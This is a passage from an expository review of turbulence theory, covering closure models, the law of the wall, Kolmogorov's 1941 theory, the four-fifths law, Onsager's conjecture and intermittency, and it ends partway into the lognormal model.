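Reynolds made little attempt to determine the stresses, because he wanted the averaged equations to work out how the mean flow and the fluctuations exchange energy. The term −Σ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ ∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ, summed over i and j, appears as a loss in the energy balance of the mean flow and as an equal gain in that of the fluctuations. Turbulence can last only if this gain makes up for the energy that viscosity turns into heat. Reynolds calculated that this is impossible for flow between parallel plates at a Reynolds number below 517. Launder (2015), in *First steps in modelling turbulence and its origins*, recounts that the referees, Stokes and Lamb, accepted Reynolds's paper grudgingly, and that Stokes called it "very obscure".

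One can derive an exact equation for the Reynolds stresses by subtracting the averaged equation from the original, multiplying the difference by another fluctuation and averaging again. The result contains ten different triple products ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′uₖ′⟩. The equations for those contain fifteen different products of four fluctuations, and the sequence never ends, as in the toy case. Pressure adds further unknowns. Since the pressure at one point depends on velocities everywhere else, its contribution involves products of velocities at separate points.

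### Replacing the stresses with a viscosity

The commonest way to close Reynolds's equations is older than the equations. The French mathematician Joseph Boussinesq presented it in 1872 and published it in 1877. Schmitt (2007), in *About Boussinesq's turbulent viscosity hypothesis*, found that Boussinesq had also averaged the equations of motion, but had treated the average of a product as the product of the averages. Boussinesq noticed that this goes wrong when groups of molecules move up and down, and dismissed the error as almost always negligible. So he lost the Reynolds stress at that step, but a few lines later he brought in something equivalent by analogy with a gas. Molecules wandering between the layers of a gas exchange momentum, which is what makes the gas viscous. If eddies do the same on a larger scale, the mean flow should obey the Navier–Stokes equations with a much larger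 viscosity. In modern notation,

−⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ = ν_T (∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ + ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ) − (2/3) k δᵢⱼ

Here k is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations per unit mass, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The last term acts like an extra pressure, which leaves the eddy viscosity ν_T as the only unknown. *Thermal Convection in Stars and in Their Atmosphere* (2020) points out that ν_T is a property of the flow, unlike ordinary viscosity, which is a property of the fluid. ν_T can't be constant, because near a wall it has to vary with distance from the wall.

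In 1925 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl proposed a formula for it. He imagined a parcel of fluid that moves a distance ℓ across the flow before it mixes with its surroundings. If it keeps its original speed on the way, it arrives with a speed that differs from the local mean by about ℓ dU/dy, where y is the distance across the flow. Assuming that the fluctuations across the flow are about as large gives

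ν_T = ℓ² |dU/dy|

Someone still has to supply this mixing length ℓ for each kind of flow, for example as a fraction of a jet's width. The formula gives no mixing on the axis of a pipe, where dU/dy is zero, although the flow there has plenty of eddies.

The k–ε model calculates the eddy viscosity from two properties of the turbulence, its energy k and its dissipation rate ε, the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat:

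ν_T = C_μ k²/ε, with C_μ usually 0.09

Apart from the constant, this is the only product of powers of k and ε that has the units of viscosity. Two more equations describe how the flow carries, creates and destroys k and ε. The equation for k approximates Reynolds's energy balance, while the one for ε is largely empirical. The standard model has five constants that its designers fitted to simple flows. Launder traces the approach to a 1942 paper by Andrei Kolmogorov, which hardly anyone noticed during the war and nobody could test properly before digital computers.

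Joseph Smagorinsky, an American meteorologist, applied the mixing-length idea in 1963 to a different kind of average. His simulation of the atmosphere computed the large eddies directly and modelled only the eddies too small for its grid. For these subgrid eddies he used

ν_s = (C_s Δ)² |S|

where Δ is the grid spacing and |S| measures the local velocity gradients. This approach, large-eddy simulation, needs a finer grid than Reynolds averaging, but the model has less to account for. The constant C_s is not really constant, however. A value of about 0.17 suits turbulence far from walls, and about 0.1 works better in a channel. The formula also adds viscosity to a smooth laminar flow, where there are no subgrid eddies, and it can only drain energy from the large eddies, although real small eddies sometimes return some.

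Schmitt directly tested Boussinesq's assumption that the Reynolds stresses, after subtracting the pressure-like part, are proportional to the rates at which the mean flow stretches and shears the fluid. Schmitt measured the agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.86 as acceptable. In simulations of channels, boundary layers and other flows, and in measurements of a jet, the assumption was "almost never verified". In the ring-shaped gap between two pipes, the Reynolds stresses still differed between directions at a position where the mean velocity gradient vanished, which no formula built only from local mean gradients can reproduce.

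Engineers still use these models every day, with good results in simple flows. In a straight pipe or channel, only one of the six stresses affects the mean velocity, so errors in the others matter little. In flows that separate from a surface or turn back on themselves, even the predicted mean velocity can be qualitatively wrong.

The analogy with a gas fails because turbulence mixes fluid over much larger distances. In air a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, and the mean velocity hardly changes over that distance. The eddies that do most of the mixing in a pipe are nearly as large as the pipe, so the stress at one point depends on the mean flow some distance away. *Direct Calculation of the Eddy Viscosity Operator in Turbulent Channel Flow* (2021) calculated this relationship from simulations. In general, the relationship requires up to 81 coefficients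 for every pair of points, whereas Boussinesq used a single number at each point.

One can also keep the exact equations for the Reynolds stresses and approximate the new unknowns in them, as Julius Rotta proposed in 1951. This avoids the eddy viscosity, but it only moves the closure problem from the stresses to the unknowns in their equations.

### Closures without fitted constants

Physicists hoped to do better by making a general assumption about the statistics. In 1941 the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov proposed treating products of four fluctuations as if the fluctuations followed a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. *Two-point Turbulence Closures in Physical Space* (2025) gives the rule, which for any four velocity components a, b, c and d reads

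⟨abcd⟩ = ⟨ab⟩⟨cd⟩ + ⟨ac⟩⟨bd⟩ + ⟨ad⟩⟨bc⟩

This closes the equations at the third level. The triple products must remain free to vary because they transfer energy between eddies of different sizes, and in a fully Gaussian flow they would be zero. This is why the approximation is called "quasi-normal".

In the early 1960s Yoshimitsu Ogura solved the resulting equations for turbulence left to decay. According to *Investigation of the transfer and dissipation of energy in isotropic turbulence* (2013), the energy of some eddies became negative, which is impossible for an average of squares, and the fault grew worse as the Reynolds number rose. Roughly speaking, each triple product T obeys

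dT/dt = Q − νk²T

where Q stands for the products of pairs, and k is now the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies. T levels off only at Q/νk², which is enormous if the viscosity is small. Real eddies tear one another apart long before that, so the flow loses its memory of earlier correlations and the triple products stay moderate.

In 1970 Steven Orszag added this effect as an extra damping rate η, so that T levels off at Q/(νk² + η). A further simplification of the flow's memory keeps the energies positive. However, *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence* (2024) notes that η contains an empirical parameter and that its form was deliberately chosen to match Kolmogorov's distribution of energy among eddies. The model is useful for calculations, but it can't explain that distribution.

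The most ambitious attempt was the direct interaction approximation, which the American physicist Robert Kraichnan published in 1959. It represents the velocity as a sum of waves. The transport term couples the waves in threes, so that waves with wavenumbers p and q drive a third with wavenumber p + q. Since each wave belongs to a huge number of these triads, Kraichnan assumed that any one triad adds only a small correction to the combined effect of all the rest. He obtained closed equations for how strongly each wave correlates with its own past and how it responds to a small push. The equations contain no fitted constants and never give negative energies.

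Kraichnan's equations give the wrong energy spectrum E(k), the energy per unit of wavenumber. They imply that E(k) falls as k^(−3/2), whereas experiments support Kolmogorov's k^(−5/3). Over a thousandfold range of eddy sizes, the two spectra differ by a factor of about three.

The error comes from how long the waves in a triad act together. If that time is τ, the rate at which energy passes to smaller eddies is roughly

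ε ≈ τk⁴E²

In Kraichnan's equations, τ is the time that a small eddy takes to sweep past a fixed point. Large eddies carry it at some speed V, so τ ≈ 1/kV, and solving for E gives

E ≈ (εV)^(1/2) k^(−3/2)

But an eddy that the flow merely carries along keeps its shape and exchanges no energy, so the relevant time is how long eddies take to distort one another. That time is about 1/(k√(kE)), which leads to E ≈ ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3).

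Adding a uniform velocity to the whole fluid, chosen at random for each run, should not affect how eddies exchange energy, but in Kraichnan's equations it does. In 1964 and 1965 he reformulated the theory to follow parcels of fluid instead of watching fixed points, and recovered the −5/3 law. *On the strength of the nonlinearity in isotropic turbulence* (2013) describes the new equations as complicated and dependent on the flow's entire history. They also did not follow automatically from the original assumption. *Robert H. Kraichnan* (2010) explains that Kraichnan altered the integrals over past history to remove the effect of the uniform velocity. *Turbulence* (2025) still calls sweeping "an enigma".

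### The law of the wall

For flow near a wall, there is a way to get an average without closing the equations at all. Let τ_w be the friction force per unit area of wall. The friction velocity u_τ = √(τ_w/ρ) then sets the scale of the velocity fluctuations, and ν/u_τ is the distance within which viscosity matters. In the 10-centimetre water pipe, u_τ is about 5 cm/s and ν/u_τ about 0.02 millimetres. By units alone, the mean velocity gradient at distance y from the wall must have the form

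dU/dy = (u_τ/y) Φ(y⁺, Re), where y⁺ = yu_τ/ν

Suppose that at some distances the wall is too far away for viscosity to matter and too close for the width of the pipe to matter. Φ must then be a constant, which engineers write as 1/κ, and integrating gives

U/u_τ = (1/κ) ln y⁺ + B

This logarithmic law goes back to Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán, and κ is the von Kármán constant. With κ = 0.39, each doubling of the distance from the wall adds about 1.8 u_τ to the mean speed. Prandtl's mixing length leads to the same law if ℓ = κy and the stress is constant. *Reconsiderations about inner layer of wall-bounded flows* (2025) disputes the constant-stress condition, because in channel data the region of nearly constant stress is not where the profile is logarithmic. This objection undermines the mixing-length derivation but does not affect the argument from units.

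The argument from units rests on an assumption of its own, namely that viscosity drops out completely. Grigory Barenblatt and Alexandre Chorin rejected it. In their alternative, which *Self-Similar Intermediate Structures in Turbulent Boundary Layers At Large Reynolds Numbers* sets out, Φ never settles to a constant and the profile is a power law whose exponent depends on Re:

U/u_τ = [(ln Re)/√3 + 5/2] (y⁺)^α, with α = 3/(2 ln Re)

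The two formulas are hard to tell apart. The table compares them for a pipe at Re = 1,000,000. For the logarithmic law, it uses κ = 0.38 and B = 4.3, which *On the streamwise velocity variance in the near-wall region of turbulent flows* (2024) fitted to simulations of pipe flow.

| y⁺ | U/u_τ, logarithmic law | U/u_τ, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| 3,000 | 25.4 | 25.0 |

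Friction measurements help to distinguish the power law from the logarithmic law. *The mean velocity profile of near-wall turbulent flow* (2014) reports that in channels the power law fits the friction well up to Re of about 60,000 to 80,000, and that the logarithmic law fits better above this. This favours the logarithmic law at high Reynolds numbers, where it ought to hold. The paper also notes that nobody has derived a closed relation for the velocity profile from the basic equations.

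Researchers who accept the logarithmic law still disagree about the value of κ. For decades the accepted value was 0.41. *Revisiting the quest for a universal log-law* (2017) gives 0.384 for the boundary layer on a flat plate, close to the 0.38 from pipe simulations. But Nagib, Lazzarini and colleagues obtained 0.44 in CICLoPE, a large pipe facility in Forlì, Italy (*High Reynolds number trends of centerline mean velocity and normal stress*, 2025). Their value comes from how the speed on the pipe's axis grows with Re, which they measured to within 0.2 per cent. According to *The late start of the mean velocity overlap layer at $y^+=\mathcal{O}(10^3)$* (2020), the two methods must agree if the logarithmic law is right.

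They might agree after all if the usual fits near the wall leave something out. Some researchers add a term proportional to y/R, where R is the pipe's radius, so that the slope against ln y⁺ becomes

1/κ + S₀ y/R

At 15 per cent of the way from the wall to the axis, a coefficient S₀ of 2.2 would make a true κ of 0.44 look like 0.384. An extra coefficient improves almost any fit, so a closer match to the profile proves little. Better support comes from *Higher DNS-resolution requirements for expanded overlap region* (2024), which finds that κ agrees with the value from friction measurements when the extra term is included. If this is correct, though, κ differs between pipes, channels and boundary layers, so it is not a universal constant. Monkewitz (2024), in *On the difficulty of determining Karman 'constants' from DNS*, writes that researchers do not agree on its value or on whether it is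 universal.

More precise instruments alone may not settle the matter. *Generalised least squares approach for estimation of the log-law parameters* (Aguiar Ferreira and Ganapathisubramani, 2026) points out that there is no agreed rule for where the logarithmic region begins and ends, and that an error in u_τ shifts both axes of the graph. The paper estimates that the radius must be well over 100,000 times ν/u_τ for the region to span even a factor of ten in distance, while CICLoPE reaches about 50,000.

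## What did Kolmogorov's 1941 theory explain?

The speed of flow near a wall depends mainly on large eddies, whose form varies with the pipe or wing that produces them. In 1941 the Moscow mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed that the statistics of small eddies in any strongly turbulent flow depend only on the viscosity and the dissipation rate ε. From this he worked out the size of the smallest eddies and how much the velocity differs between neighbouring points. The theory, now called K41, agrees well with many measurements, but most of it rests on hypotheses about turbulence rather than a derivation from the Navier–Stokes equations.

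### Richardson's cascade and Taylor's simplification

Poncelet's idea that large eddies turn into smaller ones reappeared in 1922 in a rhyme by the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, which begins "Big whirls have little whirls that feed on their velocity" and ends with viscosity. In this picture, a pump or the wind supplies energy to the largest eddies, which are nearly as big as the flow. These break up into smaller eddies, which break up in turn. The transport term (u·∇)u drives the process by turning longer ripples into shorter ones. Viscosity has little effect until the eddies are so small that friction stops them before they can break up again and turns their energy into heat. Eyink (2024), in *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*, traces the name "energy cascade" to an abstract that the Norwegian-born chemist Lars Onsager published in 1945.

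Taylor made the statistics more manageable in 1935 by studying isotropic turbulence, in which averages are the same at every point and in every direction. The flow behind a grid of bars in a wind tunnel comes close to this. Isotropy removes most of the unknowns. The dissipation rate, for instance, generally depends on all nine velocity gradients, but in isotropic turbulence one of them is enough:

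ε = 15ν⟨(∂u₁/∂x₁)²⟩

An experimenter can therefore find ε with a single probe. But turbulence in pipes, jets and wakes is not isotropic, because the mean flow makes one direction different from the others.

### Kolmogorov's three hypotheses

Kolmogorov got around this by considering only the differences between velocities at nearby points. A large eddy carries both points along together, so it contributes little to the difference. In *The Local Structure of Turbulence in Incompressible Viscous Fluid for Very Large Reynolds Numbers* (1941, reprinted in English in 1991), a paper of five pages, he also measured positions from a point that moves with the fluid. This removes the sweeping that later spoiled Kraichnan's first closure. He called turbulence locally isotropic if the probabilities of these velocity differences are the same everywhere in a small region, do not change with time, and stay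 the same when one rotates or reflects the axes. The theory then consists of three hypotheses:

1. In any turbulent flow with a large enough Reynolds number, the turbulence is locally isotropic, to a good approximation, in regions much smaller than the whole flow and away from its boundaries.
2. In locally isotropic turbulence, ν and ε alone determine the probabilities of the velocity differences.
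3. If all the distances between the points are much larger than the smallest eddies, ε alone determines these probabilities.

Kolmogorov wrote that he could not rigorously prove such a general claim as local isotropy, but he gave his reasons for believing it in a footnote. The footnote describes a cascade much like Richardson's, although it mentions only Prandtl. Eddies break up chaotically into smaller ones, so after enough steps the small eddies should keep no trace of the original flow's direction.

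*Mathematical Theorems on Turbulence* (Drivas, 2026) quotes the mathematician Yakov Sinai, who once asked Kolmogorov how he had found his laws. Kolmogorov answered that he had studied measurements for half a year. Agreement with data from the 1930s is therefore weaker evidence for K41 than agreement with later data.

### What follows from the units

Kinematic viscosity has units of m²/s, and ε has units of m²/s³, which is the same as watts per kilogram. For ν^a ε^b to be a length, the powers of metres must add up to 1 and those of seconds to 0, so 2a + 2b = 1 and a + 3b = 0. The only solution is a = 3/4 and b = −1/4. The smallest eddies therefore have a size of about

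η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4)

For air with ν = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s and ε = 1 W/kg, the size of the smallest eddies, η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), is 0.24 millimetres. Because of the fourth root, η depends only weakly on how hard the air is stirred, and ten thousand times as much dissipation makes the smallest eddies only ten times smaller.

Distances r that are much larger than η and much smaller than the largest eddies make up the inertial range. There, by the third hypothesis, only ε and r matter. Their product has the units of a velocity cubed, so the average of the p-th power of a velocity difference must be

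S_p(r) = ⟨(δu)^p⟩ = C_p (εr)^(p/3)

Here S_p is the structure function of order p, δu is the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart, measured along the line joining them, and C_p is a pure number. Kolmogorov's first paper gives only the case p = 2, the two-thirds law.

The cascade leads to the same formula. An eddy of size r and speed u has kinetic energy of about u² per unit mass and passes it to smaller eddies in a time of about r/u, so energy moves down the cascade at a rate of about u³/r. If no energy is lost on the way, this rate equals ε at every size, and u is about (εr)^(1/3). The table applies this formula to air at 1 W/kg.

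| Eddy size r | Speed (εr)^(1/3) | Time r/u | Reynolds number of the eddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 s | 67,000 |
| 10 cm | 0.46 m/s | 0.22 s | 3,100 |
| 1 cm | 0.22 m/s | 0.05 s | 140 |
| 1 mm | 0.10 m/s | 0.01 s | 7 |
| 0.24 mm | 0.06 m/s | 0.004 s | 1 |

At the size η the eddy's own Reynolds number is 1, which means that friction has caught up with inertia.

The energy spectrum E(k) has units of m³/s². The only combination of ε and k with those units is

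E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

Alexander Obukhov published the spectral version of K41, now its best-known form, in 1941. *Quantum turbulence in Bose-Einstein condensates* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov himself never worked with waves.

The exponent p/3 follows from units only if L, the size of the largest eddies, has no influence on small eddies. Otherwise, one could multiply (εr)^(p/3) by any power of r/L, which would change the exponent of r but not the units. Lev Landau soon questioned the hypothesis that L has no influence.

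### Measurements at sea and in the laboratory

A good test of the −5/3 law needs a wide gap between the sizes of the largest and smallest eddies. If the largest eddies have size L and speed U and lose their energy in a time of about L/U, then ε is roughly U³/L, and the ratio of the smallest eddy size to the largest, η/L, is about Re^(−3/4). At Re = 10,000, the smallest eddies are about a thousandth the size of the largest. Viscosity affects the lower part of that range and the apparatus affects the upper part, which leaves less of it for testing the law.

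Grant, Stewart and Moilliet (1962), in *Turbulence spectra from a tidal channel*, studied a flow with a wider gap between its largest and smallest eddies. The tide in a channel on Canada's Pacific coast ran at a Reynolds number of about 10⁸, for which the same estimate puts the smallest eddies at a millionth of the size of the largest. They measured the water's speed with a heated film attached to a ship, since faster water cools the film more. The biggest eddies moved the ship, which made the readings useless at those sizes, but the probe could still measure the much smaller eddies that K41 describes. The energy followed k^(−5/3) over several factors of ten in k.

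Experimenters have since measured spectra in hundreds of other flows, including grid turbulence in wind tunnels and winds over land and water. Most measure only the velocity component along the mean flow. The constant in that component's spectrum averages 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.055. In isotropic turbulence, this corresponds to C of about 1.6 in the formula for E(k) and C₂ of about 2.1 in the two-thirds law. In air dissipating energy at 1 W/kg, the velocities at points a centimetre apart should therefore typically differ by about 0.3 m/s.

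Much of the scatter probably comes from the instruments. In one set of atmospheric measurements, the spread halved when the experimenters kept only the records with little hot-wire drift. The constant also shows no trend with Reynolds number except at low values. For velocities along the mean flow, the constant settles by a microscale Reynolds number of 50. This number grows roughly as the square root of Re, and it must reach about 1,000 before the spectra of velocities across the flow fall as steeply as k^(−5/3).

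Flows with very different large eddies thus share the same constant to within about 10 per cent, which strongly supports Kolmogorov's main idea. K41 gives no way to calculate the constant, because dimensional analysis cannot determine a pure number. Its exponents are also inexact. Drivas cites simulations in which S₂ grows as r^0.72 instead of the predicted r^0.67, and the discrepancy is larger for higher-order structure functions.

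### The four-fifths law

One part of K41 does come from the Navier–Stokes equations. In *Dissipation of energy in the locally isotropic turbulence*, another paper of 1941, Kolmogorov derived a formula for the third-order structure function with no unknown constant:

S₃(r) = −(4/5) εr

To see where it comes from, write the equation of motion at two points separated by r, subtract one from the other, multiply by the velocity difference δu and average. If the turbulence is homogeneous, averages depend only on r and the pressure term vanishes. That leaves

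½ ∂⟨|δu|²⟩/∂t + ½ ∇ᵣ·⟨|δu|²δu⟩ = ν∇ᵣ²⟨|δu|²⟩ − 2ε

where δu now stands for the whole vector and ∇ᵣ for rates of change as r varies. An outside force that stirs only the largest eddies adds almost nothing at small r.

This equation has the usual closure problem, since it contains averages of both second and third order. In the inertial range, however, the second-order terms drop out. The time derivative is negligible if the small eddies are statistically steady, and the viscous term is negligible if r is well above η. All that remains is

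∇ᵣ·⟨|δu|²δu⟩ = −4ε

The next step is to add this up over a ball of radius r. In isotropic turbulence the average has the same outward component all over the surface, so that component times the surface area 4πr² equals −4ε times the volume 4πr³/3, which makes the component −(4/3)εr. It is the sum of S₃ and a contribution from each of the two sideways velocities. For isotropic flow of constant density, each of these two contributions is a third of S₃, so the total is (5/3)S₃. Setting this equal to −(4/3)εr gives the four-fifths law, S₃ = −(4/5)εr.

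The minus sign means that strong movements of two points towards each other outweigh strong movements apart, so the velocity differences can't be Gaussian.

The derivation assumes homogeneity, isotropy, steadiness of the small eddies, and a viscous term that vanishes at fixed r as ν goes to zero. The rest of K41 requires one more assumption, which the equations give no reason to make. *Convex integration and phenomenologies in turbulence* (2019) calls it self-similarity: velocity differences at one distance have the same probability distribution as those at another once they are multiplied by the ratio of the distances raised to a power h. S₃ then grows as r^(3h), and since the four-fifths law requires 3h = 1, every S_p must grow as r^(p/3).

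Mathematicians have also struggled to prove the four-fifths law itself for solutions of the equations. *A sufficient condition for the Kolmogorov 4/5 law for stationary martingale solutions* (2018) derives it for randomly forced flows under a weak condition on dissipation. *Kolmogorov 4/5 law for the forced 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2023) proves a version for specially constructed solutions, to its authors' knowledge the first example with a rigorous proof. Homogeneity and isotropy are less essential than they seem. According to *Local 4/5-Law and Energy Dissipation Anomaly in Turbulence*, the law should hold in any part of a single flow if one averages over that region, a stretch of time and all directions of r, although this theorem requires other assumptions.

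In experiments the four-fifths law is harder to confirm than the two-thirds law. *Quantum turbulence in Bose-Einstein condensates* finds this surprising, because the two-thirds law rests only on dimensional hypotheses. Part of the explanation is in the term that the derivation drops. With viscosity kept, the isotropic formula is

S₃ = −(4/5) εr + 6ν dS₂/dr

Under the two-thirds law with C₂ = 2.1, the viscous term cancels about half of the four-fifths value at r = 10η and still cancels about 2 per cent at r = 100η. In most laboratory flows, a separation of 100η is no longer small compared with the largest eddies. *Recovering Isotropic Statistics in Turbulence Simulations* likewise describes a slow approach to the four-fifths law, even at the highest Reynolds numbers computers could reach.

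### Does dissipation need viscosity?

K41 treats ε as given, and Kolmogorov assumed that it stays finite however small the viscosity becomes. This is odd at first sight, because in homogeneous turbulence

ε = ν⟨|∇u|²⟩

and in a laminar flow of fixed speed and shape, a tenth of the viscosity gives a tenth of the dissipation. In a turbulent flow, lower viscosity lets the cascade continue to smaller eddies with steeper gradients. If the mean square gradient grows as 1/ν, the product does not change. Researchers call this the dissipation anomaly, or the zeroth law of turbulence, and they test it by checking whether D = εL/U³ levels off as Re rises.

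The first evidence was crude. Bossut found that resistance grows as the square of the speed, which implies that the power needed to overcome it grows as U³ and does not depend on viscosity. Eyink reviews the later evidence. In 1943 Hugh Dryden measured how quickly turbulence decays behind a grid and found that its energy falls at a rate of about 0.2 u′³/L, where u′ is the size of the fluctuations and L is the size of the large eddies. In 1984 Katepalli Sreenivasan compiled data from several kinds of grid and gave the first systematic evidence that the coefficient becomes independent of Re. The drag coefficient of a disk facing the stream also levels off as Re increases.

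Flow inside a pipe depends on how rough the walls are. Johann Nikuradse found in 1933 that as Re rises, the dimensionless friction keeps falling slowly in smooth pipes but levels off in pipes with sand grains glued to the wall. In the eighteenth century, the French engineer Antoine de Chézy had already attributed seasonal changes in the drag of Paris's water canals to algae and moss.

Simulations of turbulence in a box without walls long seemed to support the anomaly too. Iyer, Drivas and colleagues (2025), in *Whither the Zeroth Law of Turbulence?*, now question this. They computed the average of |δu|³, which ignores the sign of the difference, and measured the exponent ζ₃ with which it grows with distance. A theorem links this exponent to dissipation. If ζ₃ stays above 1, D must fall at least as fast as Re^(−α), with

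α = 3(ζ₃ − 1)/(3 + ζ₃)

In the simulations, ζ₃ rose past 1 as Re increased, and extrapolation gave 1.066, which corresponds to α = 0.049. The measured D fell at very nearly the rate given by this α. At that rate, raising Re a millionfold would only halve D.

The result is tentative because the error bars on ζ₃ include 1. Iyer and colleagues accept that D might still level off at higher Re. *Efficiency of turbulence* (2025) reports simulations in which D begins to level off at Re of about 10,000, and a simplified model that agrees with the anomaly at much higher Re. Eyink points out that no data could rule out an extremely slow decay. Iyer and colleagues don't dispute the evidence from wakes and rough walls, so the doubt concerns turbulence away from solid surfaces. The four-fifths law doesn't settle whether D levels off, because it holds for any α below 1.

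### Onsager's one-third threshold

Onsager argued that if the rate of dissipation does not depend on viscosity, turbulence could lose energy even in a fluid with no viscosity. The proof that Euler's equations for a frictionless fluid conserve energy does not rule this out, because it requires the velocity to have a derivative at every point, and the velocity in a flow with ever smaller eddies need not have one.

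K41 also suggests how energy could disappear without friction. An eddy of size r passes on its energy in a time proportional to r^(2/3), so each halving of size takes 0.63 times as long as the one before. Energy could therefore pass through infinitely many halvings in a finite time, about 2.7 times as long as the first halving takes.

In 1949 Onsager stated that such a flow cannot satisfy

|u(x + r) − u(x)| ≤ C|r|^h

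for any h greater than 1/3, because otherwise it would conserve energy. The exponent h measures smoothness. For an ordinary smooth flow h is 1, and points a thousand times closer together have velocities a thousand times more alike. If h is 1/3, the difference shrinks only tenfold.

Onsager never published a proof, although Eyink reports that he had worked out the essential steps and sent the key identity to von Kármán and Chia-Chiao Lin in 1945. Eyink published the first proof in 1994 under a somewhat stronger condition. The same year, Peter Constantin, Weinan E and Edriss Titi found a much simpler one. Blur the velocity by averaging it over a distance ℓ. The blurred flow loses energy to the eddies that the blurring hides, at a rate equal to its gradient times the stress from those eddies. The gradient is at most about ℓ^h/ℓ and the stress about ℓ^(2h), so the loss is at most about

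ℓ^h/ℓ × ℓ^(2h) = ℓ^(3h−1)

If h is greater than 1/3, this goes to zero as ℓ shrinks. But ℓ is only the resolution at which we observe the flow, and the fluid's energy loss can't depend on it, so the true loss must be zero.

In K41, velocity differences between points a distance r apart grow as r^(1/3), which is right at Onsager's threshold. But Onsager's result does not depend on Kolmogorov's, because it concerns a single flow and makes no assumptions about probabilities.

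The converse, that flows rougher than the threshold can lose energy, took much longer to prove. Such flows satisfy Euler's equations only in a weaker sense, in that the equations hold after blurring over any distance. By 2015 mathematicians had built examples with h up to 1/5. Philip Isett reached every value below 1/3 in *A Proof of Onsager's Conjecture* (2016), which appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2018. In his example, the fluid starts at rest, moves with no force acting on it, and comes to rest again. The method, convex integration, starts from a smooth flow that satisfies the equations except for an error with the form of a Reynolds stress. It adds fine ripples whose averaged products cancel most of that error, and repeats this with ever finer ripples. *Onsager's conjecture for admissible weak solutions* (2017) gives a shorter proof that also lets mathematicians choose how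 the energy changes over time.

In these solutions, a fluid can start moving by itself, which real fluids don't do. Eyink calls the solutions "wildly non-unique", because the same starting state can lead to many different flows. Drivas says that a flow obtained from the Navier–Stokes equations by letting viscosity go to zero can never gain energy without a force, and that flows obtained this way should be rare exceptions among all the rough solutions. Isett's theorem therefore shows that Euler's equations permit the rough solutions it constructs, but not that real turbulence approaches one.

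The case of exactly one-third is also unsettled, so Drivas still counts Onsager's conjecture as open. Flows with the same averaged roughness can differ in whether they lose energy. When two streams slide past each other along a sharp surface, only pairs of points on opposite sides of the surface have different velocities. The share of such pairs is proportional to r, so the average of |δu|³ grows as r, just as K41 predicts for turbulence. Yet this flow conserves energy, because no fluid crosses the surface. A shock wave in a gas has the same averaged roughness and does lose energy. Drivas guesses that incompressible flows at the threshold can lose energy too, but he writes that recent results, including the simulations with falling dissipation, have weakened the intuition behind this guess.

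## Where does Kolmogorov's theory fail?

K41's formula for the structure function, S_p ∝ r^(p/3), works well near p = 3, where the four-fifths law fixes the exponent, but measured exponents fall further below p/3 as p rises above 3. Higher orders give more weight to rare, violent velocity differences. If one difference in a million is ten times the usual size, these rare differences add only 0.01 per cent to the mean square, but they contribute a million times as much to the mean twelfth power as all the others combined. The failure at high p therefore suggests that K41 leaves out bursts. Physicists call this burstiness intermittency, and they call exponents that differ from p/3 anomalous.

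### Landau's objection

Landau criticised K41 at a meeting in Kazan in 1942 and again in a footnote to his 1944 textbook, according to *Large Fluctuations in Stochastic Models of Turbulence* (2020). Kolmogorov's formulas contain only the mean dissipation rate ε, but dissipation varies from place to place in a way that depends on the large eddies.

Consider a flow where ε is 1.8 W/kg in one half and 0.2 W/kg in the other, so the mean is 1 W/kg. If K41 holds exactly within each half, S₂ is proportional to the average of ε^(2/3), which is 0.91, and S₆ to the average of ε², which is 1.64. In a uniform flow with the same mean, both averages would be 1. Only S₃, which is proportional to ε itself, depends on the mean alone. The constants C_p for p other than 3 therefore can't be the same in every flow.

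The exponents in this example are still p/3, and C₂ changes by only 9 per cent. Landau could therefore be right even though experiments find nearly the same C₂ in very different flows.

Researchers disagree about what Landau meant. *On Landau's prediction for large-scale fluctuation of turbulence energy dissipation* (Mouri, Takaoka and colleagues, 2005) argues that he was writing about universality, and that later readers misread his remark as a prediction of small-scale bursts because Kolmogorov gave him too much credit in 1962. *Does intermittency affect the inertial transfer rate in stationary isotropic turbulence?* (2021) calls the footnote "notoriously difficult to understand", partly because the textbook had just defined ε as a mean. *Robert H. Kraichnan* credits Kraichnan at least as much as Landau for the now standard version of the argument.

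Mouri and colleagues also tested the objection, using hot wires behind a grid in a wind tunnel. Even when they averaged the dissipation over about 17 centimetres, the typical size of the eddies that carry most of the energy, its fluctuations were roughly as large as its mean. They found that these fluctuations affect the statistics of small eddies. *Large-scale lognormal fluctuations in turbulence velocity fields* (2008) argues that this effect need not destroy universality, because the large-scale fluctuations have the same kind of distribution in different flows.

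### Bursts in the small eddies

Onsager suspected a different kind of unevenness. In a 1945 letter to Lin, which Drivas cites, he wrote that "spottiness" in the velocity differences might make the energy spectrum steeper than k^(−5/3). *Qian Jian and His Contribution to Small-Scale Turbulence Studies* (2021) recounts that George Batchelor and Alan Townsend found the first evidence of such spottiness four years later, in grid turbulence. They described the energy of small eddies as "very unevenly distributed in space", with active regions separated by quiet ones.

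This unevenness changes the exponents if it grows as the eddies get smaller. If dissipation becomes patchier at each step of the cascade, it alters S_p by a factor that depends on the distance r. A fixed difference in ε between two halves of the flow alters S_p by the same factor at every r, which leaves the exponents unchanged.

In 1984 Fabien Anselmet and colleagues published measurements of high-order structure functions whose exponents curved away from the straight line p/3. *Resource Letter TF-1* reports that the measured exponents agree across many experiments and with simulations, and that they are the same even in fast-flowing superfluid helium. Most experimenters obtain the exponents by plotting S_p against S₃ instead of r, which gives a straight line over a wider range.

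### The lognormal model

In 1962 Kolmogorov and Obukhov replaced the mean ε with ε_r, the average dissipation inside a sphere of radius r. The structure function then becomes

S_p ∝ ⟨ε_r^(p/3)⟩ r^(p/3)

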